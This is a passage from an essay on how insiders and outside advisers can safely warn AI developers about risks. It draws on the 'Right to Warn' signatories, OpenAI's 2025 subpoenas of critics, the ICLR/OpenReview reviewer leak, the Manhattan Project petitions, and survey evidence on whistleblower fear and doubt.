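The named signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter seem to have found or kept work afterwards. Kokotajlo now runs a forecasting organisation, Neel Nanda still leads a team at Google DeepMind, and two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, work at Anthropic. AI safety researchers were in demand, which may not be true of whistleblowers in other industries. Outcomes are known only for the seven signatories who gave their names, and of those only Nanda still worked at one of the companies the letter criticised.

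Even the named signatories gave few details. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained about this, and the signatories blamed their confidentiality agreements. A channel to the developers avoids this problem because the developers already own the secrets.

### Subpoenas to outside critics

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed several of its outside critics. AIWI counts more than seven nonprofits that received subpoenas. OpenAI demanded information about the groups' funding, their communications with Elon Musk and their discussions of SB 53, a bill then before the California legislature. One group lost its insurance cover. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticised the subpoenas.

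OpenAI said it was defending itself against a lawsuit in which Musk sought to block its conversion into a more conventional company. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, said OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating with groups that had opposed the conversion. One recipient, Encode, had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, so OpenAI had an understandable reason to ask it about Musk. Courts also routinely allow parties to seek evidence from outsiders.

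That reason explains the subpoena's other requests less well. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said the subpoena also sought his private messages about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode said Musk did not fund it. Whatever OpenAI intended, answering a subpoena uses up a small organisation's time and money, and other critics may stay quiet to avoid one.

The former employees in Calvin's messages had the most to fear. If the academic or the researcher sends advice through a nonprofit that later receives a subpoena, the company could learn who wrote it. The nonprofit can reduce this risk by promptly deleting old messages, but once it expects a lawsuit, it must keep any relevant records.

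### The OpenReview leak

A software fault can reveal advisers' identities without any legal action. Many AI conferences manage peer review through a website called OpenReview. Reviewers there give technical criticism to authors who may control their future jobs or grants, and the authors normally cannot see the reviewers' names. The site keeps those names, so it offers reviewers confidentiality rather than anonymity.

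On November 27, 2025, OpenReview learned that anyone could obtain these names. Its programming interface, which lets other software request data from the site, answered certain profile searches without checking whether the user had permission to see the results, so a user could find a paper's reviewers by searching for the right group. OpenReview fixed the fault within about an hour, but people had already copied the names of reviewers for thousands of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

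People reportedly used the leaked names to intimidate reviewers or offer them money. The conference threatened to reject the papers of anyone who exploited the leak and to ban them from future conferences. It also assigned new senior reviewers and reset all scores to what they were before the discussion between authors and reviewers. Because the organisers could no longer tell whether a reviewer had raised a score after being persuaded or pressured, authors who had honestly persuaded a reviewer also lost the increase.

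An ordinary access-control mistake caused the leak, and encrypting the reviews in transit would not have prevented it. OpenReview had a practical reason to keep the names, since organisers must assign papers and check for conflicts of interest. A channel for safety advice has less need for names. It could check once that a sender is qualified, issue a token and discard the name, much as NASA returns the identity strip. A similar fault would then expose the messages but not a list of who sent them.

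### Signed advice to the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows what can happen when qualified people give signed advice to a small secret group. On June 11, 1945, seven scientists at the project's laboratory in Chicago completed the Franck Report, named after their chairman, the physicist James Franck. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would make a nuclear arms race more likely. They proposed first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many countries, in a desert or on a barren island.

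When Franck joined the project, he obtained a promise that he could put his views to senior officials before the United States used the bomb. He took the report to Washington, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson was unavailable, so Franck left it with Stimson's office. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, added a covering note that criticised the report for overlooking the lives that using the bomb might save. It is unclear whether Stimson read the report. Soon afterwards, a panel of four leading scientists, including Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war.

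The physicist Leo Szilard, one of the seven, then wrote a petition to President Truman. Seventy people signed the final version, dated July 17. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the surrender terms in detail and still refused to surrender, and even then to consider the moral responsibilities.

| Date in 1945 | What happened to the petition | What happened to the bomb |
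|---|---|---|
| July 17 | Szilard and his colleagues finished it | The project had tested the first bomb the day before |
| July 24 | Compton passed it to the Army | |
| July 25 | It reached General Leslie Groves, who ran the project | The Army issued the order to use the bomb |
| August 1 | Groves sent it to Stimson's office | |
| August 6 | Truman had not seen it | The United States bombed Hiroshima |

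The petition took 15 days to reach Stimson's office and arrived a week after the order it was meant to influence. The signatures gave it authority but did not make Groves pass it on any faster. An anonymous petition would probably have done no better, because it would have had to go through the same people. A delivery deadline and a receipt from the recipient would have addressed the delay more directly than anonymity. Faster delivery still might not have changed the outcome, since Truman's senior advisers had already considered and rejected a demonstration.

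Most of the authors suffered no obvious harm. Glenn Seaborg, one of the seven who signed the Franck Report, later chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, and Eugene Rabinowitch, another signer, helped found the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Szilard had more trouble. After the war the Army classified his petition when he wanted to publish it, and he left the atomic project in 1946, when Groves opposed keeping him on. But Groves had distrusted him for years and had tried to have him interned in 1942, so the petition was at most one cause of his departure. Anonymity would have given Szilard little protection, because his opinions were as well known as those of the two objectors at the researcher's company.

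The laboratory also polled 150 of its scientists in July 1945. Forty-six percent favoured a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by another chance to surrender, and 26% favoured a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers. Only 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily. A poll like this lets people express doubts without writing anything that could identify them. But a military demonstration could have meant bombing a Japanese target, so officials could interpret the most popular answer as they liked. If the eight executives polled their staff, they would need to ask about a specific action, such as repeating the network test before release.

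### What AI staff know about reporting channels

There is little survey evidence on how AI company staff view their own reporting channels. In AIWI's survey, over 90% of insiders could not name an outside support organisation and about half doubted their own judgement. The survey does not show how many staff know about their employer's anonymous line or believe it would protect them.

AIWI's sample size and recruitment method both affect how much its results mean. With 100 randomly chosen respondents, a result of 90% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, and a result of 50% about ten. Recruitment could introduce a larger error, which surveying more people in the same way would not remove. A group that campaigns for whistleblowers will most easily reach people already interested in whistleblowing. These people probably know more about support organisations than their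 colleagues do, so the share of all staff who don't know about them may be higher than 90%. They may also distrust their employers more than average, which would make a question about trust harder to interpret.

An outside body could recruit respondents more fairly by drawing names at random from the bylines of a company's technical papers or from professional networking sites. It could then report how many people refused to answer. Respondents should not have to say which team they work on. The survey could ask whether they know how to send an anonymous warning, whether they think the company could trace it, and whether they expect anyone to act on it.

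Doubt that anyone will act seems to discourage people from giving warnings about as often as fear of retaliation does. In Beri and Baker's cases, fear discouraged at least 43% of people and doubt at least 40%. All of them gave warnings anyway, so the figures may be higher among people who stayed silent. Most of the survivors Callisto surveyed had similar doubts. A channel that guarantees anonymity but never shows a result would address only the fear of retaliation.

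The surveys and cases also both indicate that fear is widespread and that retaliation is hard to prove. The staff surveys and the inspector general's inquiry at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suggested this. In the OpenAI case, both sides agree that the researchers lost their jobs but disagree about why. Such a dispute may make staff more cautious even if the company is telling the truth.

### Threats to outside advisers

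Almost all of this evidence concerns employees. Only two of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers were definitely outsiders: Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, and Erin Brockovich, who investigated pollution by a Californian utility. Neither is among the four known to have received death threats, but two cases are almost no evidence about the risk. Even if 70% of all outsiders received such threats, there would be a 9% chance that neither of two chosen at random had received one.

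Subpoenas are among the better-documented forms of pressure on outside critics of AI companies, partly because they leave legal records. A private threat leaves a record only if the recipient reports it, and an academic who loses access to a company's models may never learn why. The lack of known attacks on people who privately advised AI developers is therefore weak evidence that giving such advice is safe. There may have been few such advisers, and any who ran into trouble may have kept quiet about it.

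Outsiders have some protection that employees lack. The eight cannot dismiss the academic, and a public threat would damage the company. But employment law would not restrain a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group in either case, and a university may be less able than a company to provide security. Beri and Baker suggest that making a whistleblower's name public can sometimes deter retaliation, because any retaliation would then be visible. Publicity could protect the academic from the company, but a violent attacker would also learn whom to look for.
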